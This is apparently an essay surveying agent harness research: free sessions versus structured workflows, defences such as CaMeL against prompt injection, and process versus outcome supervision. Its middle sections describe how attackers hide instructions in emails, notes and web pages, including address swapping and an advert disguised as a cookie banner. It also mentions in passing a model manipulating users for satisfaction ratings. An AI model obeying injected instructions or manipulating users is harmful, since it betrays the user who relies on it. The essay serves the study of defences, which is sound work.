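Finally, they added more agents. They ran these tests on the 14 competitions left after removing those that Gemma could already solve and those that Kimi K3 could not. The single session's medal rate on those 14 was 55.7% (48.2% to 62.9%).

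| Arrangement compared with one free session | Competitions | Free session's lead in medal rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start each time, best result kept | 29 | 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6) |
| Continue from the latest solution | 29 | 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) |
| Continue from the best solution | 29 | 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8) |
| UCB1 | 29 | 6.6 (0.4 to 12.9) |
| Agent encouraged to delegate to subagents | 14 | 10.5 (−1.0 to 22.0) |
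| Three agents in parallel | 14 | 3.3 (−8.2 to 14.9) |
| Three agents in parallel that message each other | 14 | 22.4 (10.8 to 33.7) |

The free session beat all four search rules, but it had other advantages besides control of the search. The free agent did not have to write up its designs or limit itself to one full training run. It also had two tools that the shorter sessions lacked, one that reported the time remaining and one that ran jobs in the background. When Brilliantov and colleagues removed both tools, its medal rate fell to 50.6% (44.8% to 56.3%). The table implies a rate of about 53% for the two best search rules, so the free session had no lead over them without the tools. The results therefore show that a free agent with both tools can do at least as well as one following a search rule, but they don't show that freedom itself raises scores.

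The agent benefited from a clock it could consult, but its medal rate dropped by 10.6 points (3.7 to 17.9) when the harness sent it short messages about the elapsed time four times during the day. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the unexpected messages distracted it.

### Four published harnesses

The arrangements above were simple versions of common designs, so Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published harnesses on the 30 competitions. MLEvolve, the closest to a fixed workflow, keeps a tree of programs and uses a formula to choose which to develop further. The model writes each new program without access to tools. In Arbor, one agent maintains a tree of ideas and others test them. AiScientist is a single conversation in which the model chooses among predefined operations, such as analysing the data or running an experiment, and keeps notes in two log files. ScienceFlow runs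 one or more workers from a written task specification.

Medal rates are percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets. A dash marks a combination that they did not report.

| Harness | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free session | 62.5 (58.3–66.7) | 60.0 (55.6–64.4) | 44.4 (37.8–51.1) | 17.8 (14.4–21.1) |
| Arbor | 45.8 (41.7–50.0) | 60.0 (56.7–63.3) | 50.0 (45.6–54.4) | – |
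| AiScientist | 47.1 (42.3–52.2) | 52.2 (46.7–57.8) | 45.6 (40.0–51.1) | 20.0 (15.6–24.4) |
| MLEvolve | 39.2 (35.0–42.5) | 50.0 (46.7–54.4) | 26.7 (21.1–32.2) | 22.2 (17.8–26.7) |
| ScienceFlow | 24.4 (18.9–30.0) | – | 34.4 (28.9–40.0) | – |

With GLM 5.2, the free session beat every published harness by at least 15 points. Results were closer with the other models. Arbor tied with the free session on Kimi K3 and scored higher on DeepSeek V4 Flash, though that difference is within the noise. The intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs on these 30 competitions, not the uncertainty about how the harnesses would do on other tasks.

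Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model, did best with MLEvolve, the most structured harness. MLEvolve's 4.4-point lead in medal rate is not statistically significant, but it beat 42.9% of human entries on average, while the free session beat 32.4%, which is a significant difference. Similarly, in office work, only the smallest model clearly gained from receiving its procedure one step at a time.

MLEvolve lost some medals by submitting the wrong program. It submits the program with the best score on its own validation data. With Kimi K3, MLEvolve trailed the free session by 10 points in medal rate, but the gap would have been about 2 points if both had always submitted their best program. Brilliantov and colleagues saw the same problem when their own harness ran independent sessions. They suggest that the scores are not comparable because each session holds back different data for validation, whereas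 a single long session can reuse one split throughout. With GLM 5.2, however, MLEvolve would have trailed by 15 points even with perfect choices.

The free session was more accurate on GLM 5.2 but used more computation. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that it cost $12.12 per run in model fees, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, because the harness resends the growing conversation at each turn. Renting the graphics processor for a day costs between $24 and $85, so the free session's total cost would be roughly 12% to 39% higher than AiScientist's. Structure saved money in this comparison, whereas Schabert and Peters' step-by-step delivery at least doubled the cost of a run.

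Brilliantov and colleagues built the free session themselves, and harnesses can be very sensitive to their settings. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum reasoning effort, MLEvolve won no medals on a set of ten competitions. At medium effort it won medals in 25% of runs, because shorter reasoning let it try more than three times as many programs. Brilliantov and colleagues adopted the better setting, repaired faults in other harnesses and tried several alternative configurations, but the harnesses' original developers might have found further improvements.

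In a second benchmark, NatureBench, agents try to beat the results of published scientific papers. With GLM 5.2, the free session succeeded on 21.7% of tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, AiScientist and the free session both succeeded on about 27%, and MLEvolve on 11.7%.

### How far the bitter lesson holds

Brilliantov and colleagues connect their findings to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first, which encourages researchers to add more, but later holds the system back. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If the lesson applies to agents, a hand-built workflow is a temporary aid that should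 fall further behind a free agent as models improve.

The comparison between MLEvolve and the free session fits this well, since MLEvolve ranked higher with Gemma and lower with each of the three stronger models. Other comparisons fit less well. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 were about equally strong in the free session, yet the free session's lead over Arbor was 16.7 points with GLM and zero with Kimi. Its leads over AiScientist and MLEvolve were also roughly half as large with Kimi as with GLM. Something besides a model's general strength must affect how well it works with a given harness.

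Search is also one of the two methods that Sutton recommends, and MLEvolve does a lot of it. The free session has no search algorithm in its harness. Its advantage probably comes from learning, since developers now train models on long coding sessions. The agent still followed a search strategy, although no programmer had written one for it. Brilliantov and colleagues found that it first built one general solution, then refined it while reusing its code, and combined several models towards the end of the run.

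*RIFT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from a very different task. An agent receives one photograph of a room and must write code for a 3D simulation of it, with doors and drawers that a simulated robot can open. Wu and colleagues ran three models in their developers' own harnesses, in the Claude Code harness, and in a minimal loop whose only tool runs commands. Scores are out of 100.

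| Model | Developer's own harness | Claude Code | Minimal loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.7 | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.6 | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 20.2 | 18.0 | 22.4 |

Changing the harness moved these scores by at most about five points, far less than changing the model did. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.1 on the same tasks in Claude Code. All of these harnesses leave the order of steps to the model, so the comparison shows that the extra tools contributed little, but it doesn't measure how much a fixed workflow would lower scores.

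Wu and colleagues also compared the agents with specialised systems that reconstruct a scene in a single pass. The best agent scored about five times as high as the best specialised system. This gap is a poor estimate of how much structure reduces performance, because the agents worked for 1.5 to 2.6 hours per task and could test their scenes in a simulator, while the specialised systems took seconds and received no feedback.

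### Structure that still helps

Some recent studies have found large benefits from adding structure, including with strong models. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that predict the stress in a material, such as rubber or brain tissue, from how far it is stretched. A program can fit the measurements and still break the laws of physics, for instance by creating energy when the material returns to its original shape, so they added a fixed inspection step. One agent, the Creator, writes the program. A second, the Inspector, reads it to check it against nine physical constraints and sends it back if it finds a violation. Tacke and colleagues then ran numerical tests to see which of the approved programs satisfied the constraints.

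With Claude Opus 4.7 as the Creator and no Inspector, 90% of programs passed and the rest were physically invalid. With Kimi K2.5, only 47% passed. Adding the Inspector raised these figures to 95% and 60%, a difference of about six programs out of 120 for Opus. The Inspector also caused unnecessary work. In the sample that Tacke and colleagues tested, 97% of the Opus programs it rejected were valid. They didn't ask the Creator to review its own work when it ran alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the second agent is necessary.

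In another variant, the Inspector could run the numerical tests when it was unsure. The pass rate rose to 83% for Kimi and was 93% for Opus. Opus sometimes skipped the tests because it was confident in a program that was wrong. Tacke and colleagues left the decision to the Inspector to measure its judgement. An engineer who wanted valid programs could have ordinary code run the tests every time, which would catch every violation they can detect.

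*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) reports larger gains in legal work. Its test contains 1,251 legal matters, each with source documents and expert criteria for the finished work. The system, Parthenon, gives an ordinary coding agent written procedures for different kinds of matter, a store of legal reference data, and tools that check details such as dates, figures and citations before the agent finishes. The agent still chooses its own actions. With the same model and harness, the share of criteria met rose from 79.8% to 89.9% for GPT-5.5 and from 82.8% to 90.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of matters that met every criterion rose from 3.8% to 11.0% for GPT-5.5 but hardly changed for Sonnet, at about 12%. The average cost per matter for GPT-5.5 fell from an estimated $1.51 to $1.29.

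Geng and Liu credit "retained, audited *procedure*" for the improvement, but their evidence for that explanation is weaker than for the gain itself. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly edited the procedures and tools for ten hard matters, and the harness kept an edit only if the score went up. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 55.8%, but individual scores swung by several points between steps, so this method would also keep some edits that scored higher by chance. None of their ablations tests the written procedures separately from the checks. The full system has 1,251 procedures, as many as there are matters in the test. Geng and Liu removed details specific to individual matters and found that the procedures shared only general legal terms with the grading criteria. Even so, a procedure written for such a narrow class of work may help mainly by telling the agent what a good answer contains.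 Schabert and Peters found the same in office work, where clearer instructions raised accuracy by more than step-by-step delivery changed it.

Harnesses matter even more for very small models. Wang and Huang designed the Mingbird harness for models that run on a laptop. Across four models and 18 tasks, it scored 0.886 out of 1, while the best of three other harnesses scored 0.631. With the smallest model (about two billion parameters), the scores were 0.821 and 0.271. The models in the other harnesses often stopped early or never called a tool. Mingbird checks the files the model produced and prevents it from finishing if they fail. Turning off five of its six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 (0.064 to 0.246) on 18 new tasks.

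Such effects may also occur in frontier models. Wang and Huang cite a study by Starace in which the choice of harness changed a frontier model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

Much of the structure that helped in these studies checks finished work, which leaves the agent free to choose its method. In *ReCreate*, for example, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one agent read the records of another agent's runs and rewrite its harness. The records showed that agents working on SWE-bench often committed their changes too early and then submitted an empty patch. A rule to inspect the patch before submitting it raised the pass rate by more than 2%. Agentless also ended with a check, but developers can run tests on a patch without adopting the rest of its workflow. Such checks add some computation, but they don't stop an agent from trying a method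 the designer had not thought of.

### Fixed structure and logging

Most of these developers built their harnesses to raise scores. Parthenon is a partial exception, since Geng and Liu also wanted lawyers to be able to trace the work. A search rule or a division of labour among agents may make a run easier to follow, but Brilliantov and colleagues did not test this.

A free agent can leave a detailed record too, because every command it runs goes through the harness, which can store the command, its output and the resulting files. Brilliantov and colleagues used such records to reconstruct what the agent had tried in a search it organised itself. They took snapshots of its code before each long job or submission, and had a language model label the techniques in each one.

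Structured harnesses don't always leave a better record. AiScientist instructs the agent to compare its candidate solutions before submitting one, but only a minority of runs contain a structured account of that decision. MLEvolve's rule for choosing a program is easy to state, but it relies on a score that a language model copies from the program's printed output, so a reviewer would still have to check whether the score is right.

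The effect of keeping a record depends on whether the harness or the agent writes it. If the harness logs commands in the background, the model receives the same input, so its accuracy can't change, and logging only uses storage and a little computation. If the agent has to write the record, this takes tokens and time, and the extra text may affect its later work. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiment, the agent had to document its designs in the shorter coding sessions but not in the free session, so comparing them combines the effects of documentation and the search rule. Running the free session with and without the documentation requirement would separate the two.

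The ablations therefore measure how much performance is lost to fixed structure, and auditability alone could reduce performance much less. A bank that needs to know which checks its agent ran can read them from a log without prescribing their order. If it needs the checks to happen every time, the harness can block a decision until the log contains them.

A log is still harder to use than a fixed workflow in some ways. After an agent has worked freely for a day, a reviewer may face thousands of lines of commands and output, with no fixed place to look for the decision that mattered. In Agentless, the files the model suspected and the patches it rejected always come from the same stages. Brilliantov and colleagues used a language model to label their records, and they did not measure how long a person would need to find an error in either kind of record. A log also cannot stop an action,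 because the reviewer reads it after the agent has acted.

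## Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted data

If an agent has to write its whole plan before it starts, people and software can check its steps before it takes them, which they can't do with a log. Many designs that require such a plan come from computer security researchers, who built them to stop prompt injection.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, so the agent may follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from the user.

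If an agent chooses all its actions before reading any outside material, that material can't add new ones. But the agent has to decide what to do before it knows what it will find.

### One request through CaMeL

Much of the later work builds on CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL develops Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and adds a way to check its plans.

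Suppose a user asks the agent to send the budget file to the address that Bob left in the meeting notes. A privileged model receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
send_file("budget", recipient=address)
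```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. At the first line, it fetches the notes and labels them with where they came from and who may read them. At the second, it passes them to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an address. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the whole folder to a stranger, the quarantined model may be misled by it, but the most it can do is return the wrong address. The privileged model never sees the notes or the address.

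The address inherits the labels of the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address without changing the order of the steps, so the fixed plan doesn't prevent this attack. Before the third line runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, its inputs and their labels. A policy might allow the file to go only to people the user named or people who already have access to it. This stops the attacker, but it also stops the file from reaching Bob if he doesn't already have access, because the interpreter can't determine which address is genuine.

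### Checking a plan before it runs

The program lists every tool the agent might call and the conditions for calling it, so a person can review it before anything happens. Software can review it too. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of every order in which its steps could run, and test the map against rules written in temporal logic. One of their examples is an agent for a security team that can cut a computer off from the network. In simplified form, one of the rules is

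AG(isolate_host ⇒ approval_requested)

AG means "in every state on every possible path", so the agent may never isolate a computer before requesting approval. If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model must repair the plan. The bank could use the same method to require a sanctions search on every path that ends in an approved account.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules and seven plans that each broke one of the rules. Their checker caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this because CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, and most of the rules concern the order of several calls. The rules can still be weaker than they look. The rule above only requires the agent to ask for approval, so a plan that ignored the answer would pass.

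### Simpler patterns

CaMeL is one of the more flexible designs of its kind. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Five of the patterns restrict what the model can decide, and the table lists these five roughly from most to least restrictive.

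| Pattern | What the model can decide | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Which ready-made action fits the request, without seeing the result | Nothing the agent does |
| Map-reduce | How to combine short, constrained answers about documents that isolated models read one at a time | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Plan-then-execute | A fixed list of tool calls, chosen in advance | The contents of a call, such as the text of an email |
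| Code-then-execute (CaMeL) | A program with branches and loops, written in advance | The values in the program, and which of its branches runs |
| Dual model | The next action at any point, while handling untrusted text only through placeholders | The values behind the placeholders |

A customer-service bot that only links people to their last order or the password page can use the first pattern and lose very little. Map-reduce suits searching a folder for invoices, where the worst outcome is that a malicious file is counted as an invoice. The sixth pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's request from the context before the model writes a reply, so that a customer can't talk a sales bot into a discount.

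Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend choosing a restriction to suit each application, which keeps the loss of performance small where the work is predictable.

### Task completion on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel software. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Task performance dropped much more in later reruns with the policies switched on.

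In *Trident* (2026), when nobody was attacking, GPT-4.1 completed 82.5% of tasks without a defence and 42.3% with CaMeL. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 86.6% to 46.4%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an agent using CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks.

The results vary by suite. In the table, CaMeL's results without attacks come from Nikolaou and colleagues, who ran each task once, and the scores under attack come from *Kairos* (2026).

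| Suite | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5, no attack | Completed with CaMeL, GPT-4.1, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 21 | 6 (29%) | 20% |
| Banking | 16 | 6 (38%) | 36% |
| Travel | 20 | 9 (45%) | 43% |
| Workspace | 40 | 28 (70%) | 49% |

The suites rank in the same order in both, but the causes of failure differ. With Haiku, the policies blocked at least six of the ten banking tasks that CaMeL didn't complete. In travel, at least ten of the eleven failures were plans that ran but didn't do what the user had asked. A better planner might fix those.

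CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. In *Trident*, the cost per run rose from 1.2 to 3.4 cents with GPT-4.1 and from 5.3 to 7.6 cents with Sonnet 4.5.

In return, CaMeL stopped every attack in that test. Without it, attackers succeeded in 34.1% of attacked runs with GPT-4.1. The undefended agent still completed 56.9% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 46.4% with CaMeL, because an agent can finish both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks without CaMeL, so adding it lowered the model's score by 40 points without preventing any attacks. But attackers succeeded in 12.9% of runs when the undefended Sonnet faced a newer set of attacks, so its perfect record on AgentDojo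 is weak evidence that it would be safe elsewhere.

Much of the loss comes from the policies and would remain even if the plan were perfect. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that enforcing them cut CaMeL's score on the banking suite to 37.5%, roughly half its score without them. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, found a similar drop with their own agent, which writes one plan per request and never revises it. It completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks with the fixed plan alone and 29% once it also checked where data could flow. The checks mostly rejected plans that used an untrusted tool's output in a sensitive action, and many legitimate tasks require doing so.

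### When the data decides the next step

Some requests can't be planned in advance. In an example from *Trident*, a manager forwards a caterer's email and the user tells the agent to do whatever the caterer asks. The email might contain an invoice, a question about the guest list, or both, so an agent that writes its program before reading the email has to guess what the task is.

Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on the data in this way, so the benchmark understates the problem for users who often make such requests. *Trident* therefore introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, 43 of which have plans that depend partly on what the agent reads. Without attacks, an undefended GPT-4.1 agent completed about 86% of the tasks. With CaMeL, the GPT-4.1 agent completed 7.4% and a Sonnet 4.5 agent completed 8.9%.

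Across 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, most of them under attack, CaMeL completed the task in 116. In 574 others, the policies blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. A program written in advance can try to allow for different emails by branching on their contents, but any call it makes in such a branch depends on untrusted data, so the policies may block it.

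In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies, and most of the failures they examined still came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program's author had not anticipated this substitution, so the program continued with the wrong data, whereas an agent that could revise its plan might have noticed the error.

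Debugging has the same difficulty. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that each patch changes what the next failure looks like, so nobody can write out all the steps beforehand. Agents that followed branching business procedures one step at a time also lost accuracy. However, those agents couldn't see later instructions, whereas CaMeL's planner can't see earlier results.

### Whether the loss has shrunk

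A fixed plan seems to reduce performance less with stronger models, though the pattern is uneven. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, and on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The figures show the share of tasks completed without CaMeL and then with CaMeL in each agent, with no policies active.

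| Model | AssetOpsBench | Multi-agent AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 → 82.1% | 86.6 → 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 → 67.0% | 91.1 → 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 → 64.3% | 78.4 → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 → 55.4% | 76.3 → 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 → 20.5% | 27.8 → 13.4% |

GPT-5.5 lost 5 and 13 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 17 and 40. Fable 5 fits the trend less well because it lost 21 points on AssetOpsBench, more than GPT-4.1 did. Its AgentDojo figures cover only the 45 tasks it didn't refuse.

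It is less clear that better models will reduce the performance loss from the policies. A stronger planner might take Bob's address from the user's contacts instead of the meeting notes, but if the address appears only in the notes, a stronger planner can't make it trustworthy. *Trident* tested the policies in November 2026, but used older models because the latest ones resist the kinds of attack in these benchmarks.

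On websites, planning first can improve accuracy. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, an agent that writes and tests a program before it contacts the live site. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks in shopping, forums and software projects. An agent without a fixed plan, given the same documentation and website functions, completed 66.7%. Attackers never hijacked Baya, but succeeded in 16.2% of attempts against the other agent. Baya took 327 seconds per task on average, nearly four times as long as the other agent.

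Several features of the test favoured Baya. It could rewrite a failed program up to three times, while the free agent had to stop after 30 steps. Chow and colleagues also prepared a documented list of functions for each website by hand, which an agent on the open web wouldn't have. Most importantly, according to an earlier analysis they cite, none of the tasks in WebArena, the benchmark they used, needs a plan that depends on what the agent reads. Their result shows that a fixed plan need not reduce accuracy when the work is predictable and the tools are well documented.

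### Agents that operate a screen

Planning is harder for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking, because the same click can do different things depending on what is open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner writes a program with branches for situations it can anticipate, such as a cookie banner covering the page. A separate model looks at the screen while the program runs and reports which situation applies.

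The screen agent's plans are much longer than CaMeL's. CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines on AgentDojo, with five tool calls and four branches. The screen agent's plans averaged 213 lines, with 41 calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan never ran. Plans become harder to read as the agent's surroundings become less predictable. Foerster and colleagues list being able to inspect a plan before it runs as one of the benefits, but they didn't test whether people can find a flaw in a plan this long.

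Foerster and colleagues report that their defence keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. This figure covers 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently solve without the defence, and counts a task as solved if any of five plans worked. With a single plan, the agent solved 31 of the 109, or 28%. It could reach the best-of-five score only if someone could tell which plan to use. The reported 19% improvement for a small model also depends on allowing three attempts. The defence added relatively little computation, using 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

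A fixed plan also leaves the attacker some influence. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, and because the plan included a step for dismissing cookie banners, the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering because the attacker chooses among actions already in the plan. Their setup had no policies, which are hard to write for clicks at screen coordinates.

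### Replanning with limited information

Newer designs let the planner revise its plan but limit the information it gets from untrusted data. When a program fails, Baya's planner receives only error messages that the trusted website functions generate. If the planner omits a required quantity, it can correct the omission without reading any product descriptions. *Kaer* (2026) limits changes to seven repair operations, such as repeating a step or giving it to another agent. This could also help a reviewer see exactly how the plan changed.

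*Trident*'s own system allows more. Its planner can ask a quarantined model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice. The system charges each answer to an influence budget, β, measured in bits. It charges signals such as a failed query to a feedback budget, σ. If everything else stays the same, an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

different courses of action. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the course at all. Three bits, enough for three yes-or-no answers, allow eight.

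With this system, GPT-4.1 completed 60.7% of ReplanInject tasks without an attack, compared with 7.4% for CaMeL and about 86% for the undefended agent. Limited replanning therefore recovered about two-thirds of the loss under CaMeL. The system did less well on the 18 tasks where the material the agent reads determines which actions it should take, completing 22% to 41% of attacked runs depending on the model. Across the four models tested, a run cost 10 to 24 cents, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents without a defence, and the system asked the user to approve about one call per attacked run.

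The budgets themselves contributed little to these results, because *Trident* set them high enough that they never took effect. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, and even a combined limit of 24 bits would let an attacker choose among nearly 17 million courses of action. *Trident* attributes the protection to hiding untrusted text from the planner, to the policies and to the user's review.

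## Training that rewards steps instead of answers

Workflows and fixed plans restrict an agent while it works. A developer can also intervene earlier, by training the model with rewards for steps that someone has checked. Suppose a model has to solve (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4 and writes:

1. The product is 4, so one of the factors must be 4.
2. If x + 3 = 4, then x = 1.
3. If 2 − x = 4, then x = −2.

Both answers are correct, but the first step is false, because the factors could also be 2 and 2, or 8 and ½. The same method gives 3 and −4 for (x + 3)(2 − x) = 6, but the correct solutions are 0 and −1.

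Outcome supervision compares only the final answers with an answer key, so it gives full marks to an algebra solution whose first line is false but whose answers are right. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the whole solution, including the false line. Process supervision grades every line and marks the first one wrong. If a solution expands the brackets correctly but makes a mistake in the last line, process supervision gives credit for the correct steps, while outcome supervision gives none. However, process supervision needs a grader who knows algebra, not just an answer key.

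### Early experiments in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The outcome-based model started from a prompt with five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each problem, and trained on those with the right final answer. The process-based model trained on full solutions written by people.

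Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which are language models that score another model's solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer. A step reward model (usually called a process reward model) learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. They used these models to choose among 96 attempts at each test problem and, in some runs, to supply the reward for further training.

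A reasoning error here means at least one wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right.

| Model trained on | Choice among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
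| Human-written solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then step reward model's scores | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Supervising the steps cut reasoning errors substantially without reducing accuracy. It needed far more labelling, because a written solution takes hundreds of tokens and a final answer takes one to four. The reasoning error rates are rough estimates. The 19.8% in the first row is the midpoint between 7.9%, which counts only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7%, which counts errors that at least one rater saw, so the small differences at the bottom of the table mean little.

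Outcome reward models did surprisingly well at reducing reasoning errors. Their predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels they had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other tasks. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but an assistant may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

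Models trained on written solutions were also better at abstaining on questions they would have got wrong. When the step reward model declined to answer the 30% of questions it was least confident about, wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. That is about a fivefold reduction, compared with about threefold for the model trained on final answers. A bank that can pass doubtful applications to senior staff would benefit from better abstention even if average accuracy were the same.

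Process supervision had a clearer advantage in accuracy on MATH, a harder set of problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024, first released by OpenAI in 2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, drawn from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since the model must have missed a mistake in each one. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

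The step reward model estimates the probability pᵢ that each step is correct, and the score of a solution is the product

p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

If four steps score 0.95 each, multiplying them gives the solution a score of 0.81. If the model gives one of the four 0.1 instead, the solution's score drops to 0.09, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Multiplying also penalises longer solutions, because twenty steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.36.

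For each test problem, Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. They compared this method with using an outcome reward model to choose the solution and with taking the most common answer.

| Test | Step reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems, 1,860 solutions each | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| 234 recent exam questions, 100 solutions each | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

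The reward models had trained on different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, but the step model's contained many carefully chosen mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models, using the large step reward model in place of human labellers so that every method could train on the same solutions. Training on step labels gave better results at every training set size. Part of the gap came from solutions like the algebra example, which an answer key marks as correct despite their bad reasoning. When the large model judged whole solutions and could reject such cases, outcome supervision improved but still did worse than step supervision.

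### The claim of a negative alignment tax

OpenAI's announcement of these results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, said that process supervision has "a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", meaning that the safer method also gave better results.

The qualification about mathematics matters because people can usually agree on whether a line of algebra follows from the one before, but it is harder to judge whether an agent was right to open a particular file. The labels were also too expensive for Lightman and colleagues to repeat their main comparison using human labelers.

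A larger limitation is that the experiment trained only the reward models and never rewarded the model that wrote the solutions for its steps. It shows that step labels produce a reward model that is better at judging finished solutions, but not what happens when a model trains against that reward model and can learn to exploit its mistakes. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* raised a related objection, that the experiments measured capability and supported the safety benefits only by analogy.

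The negative tax was also relative to the alternatives tested, an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and a stronger alternative was available within two years.

### Rewards for checkable answers

The stronger alternative was large-scale reinforcement learning on final answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model called R1-Zero without human-written reasoning. Ordinary software checked the answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on code. A correct solution earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. A second reward covered only the format, such as putting the reasoning between the right tags.

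For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. The training algorithm then compared each solution's reward r with those of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes a solution more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and all 16 have the same format reward, each correct solution gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every step in a solution gets the same A, so the false first step in the algebra example would get the same +1.73 as a sound one.

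Training with this crude signal raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unsupervised because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

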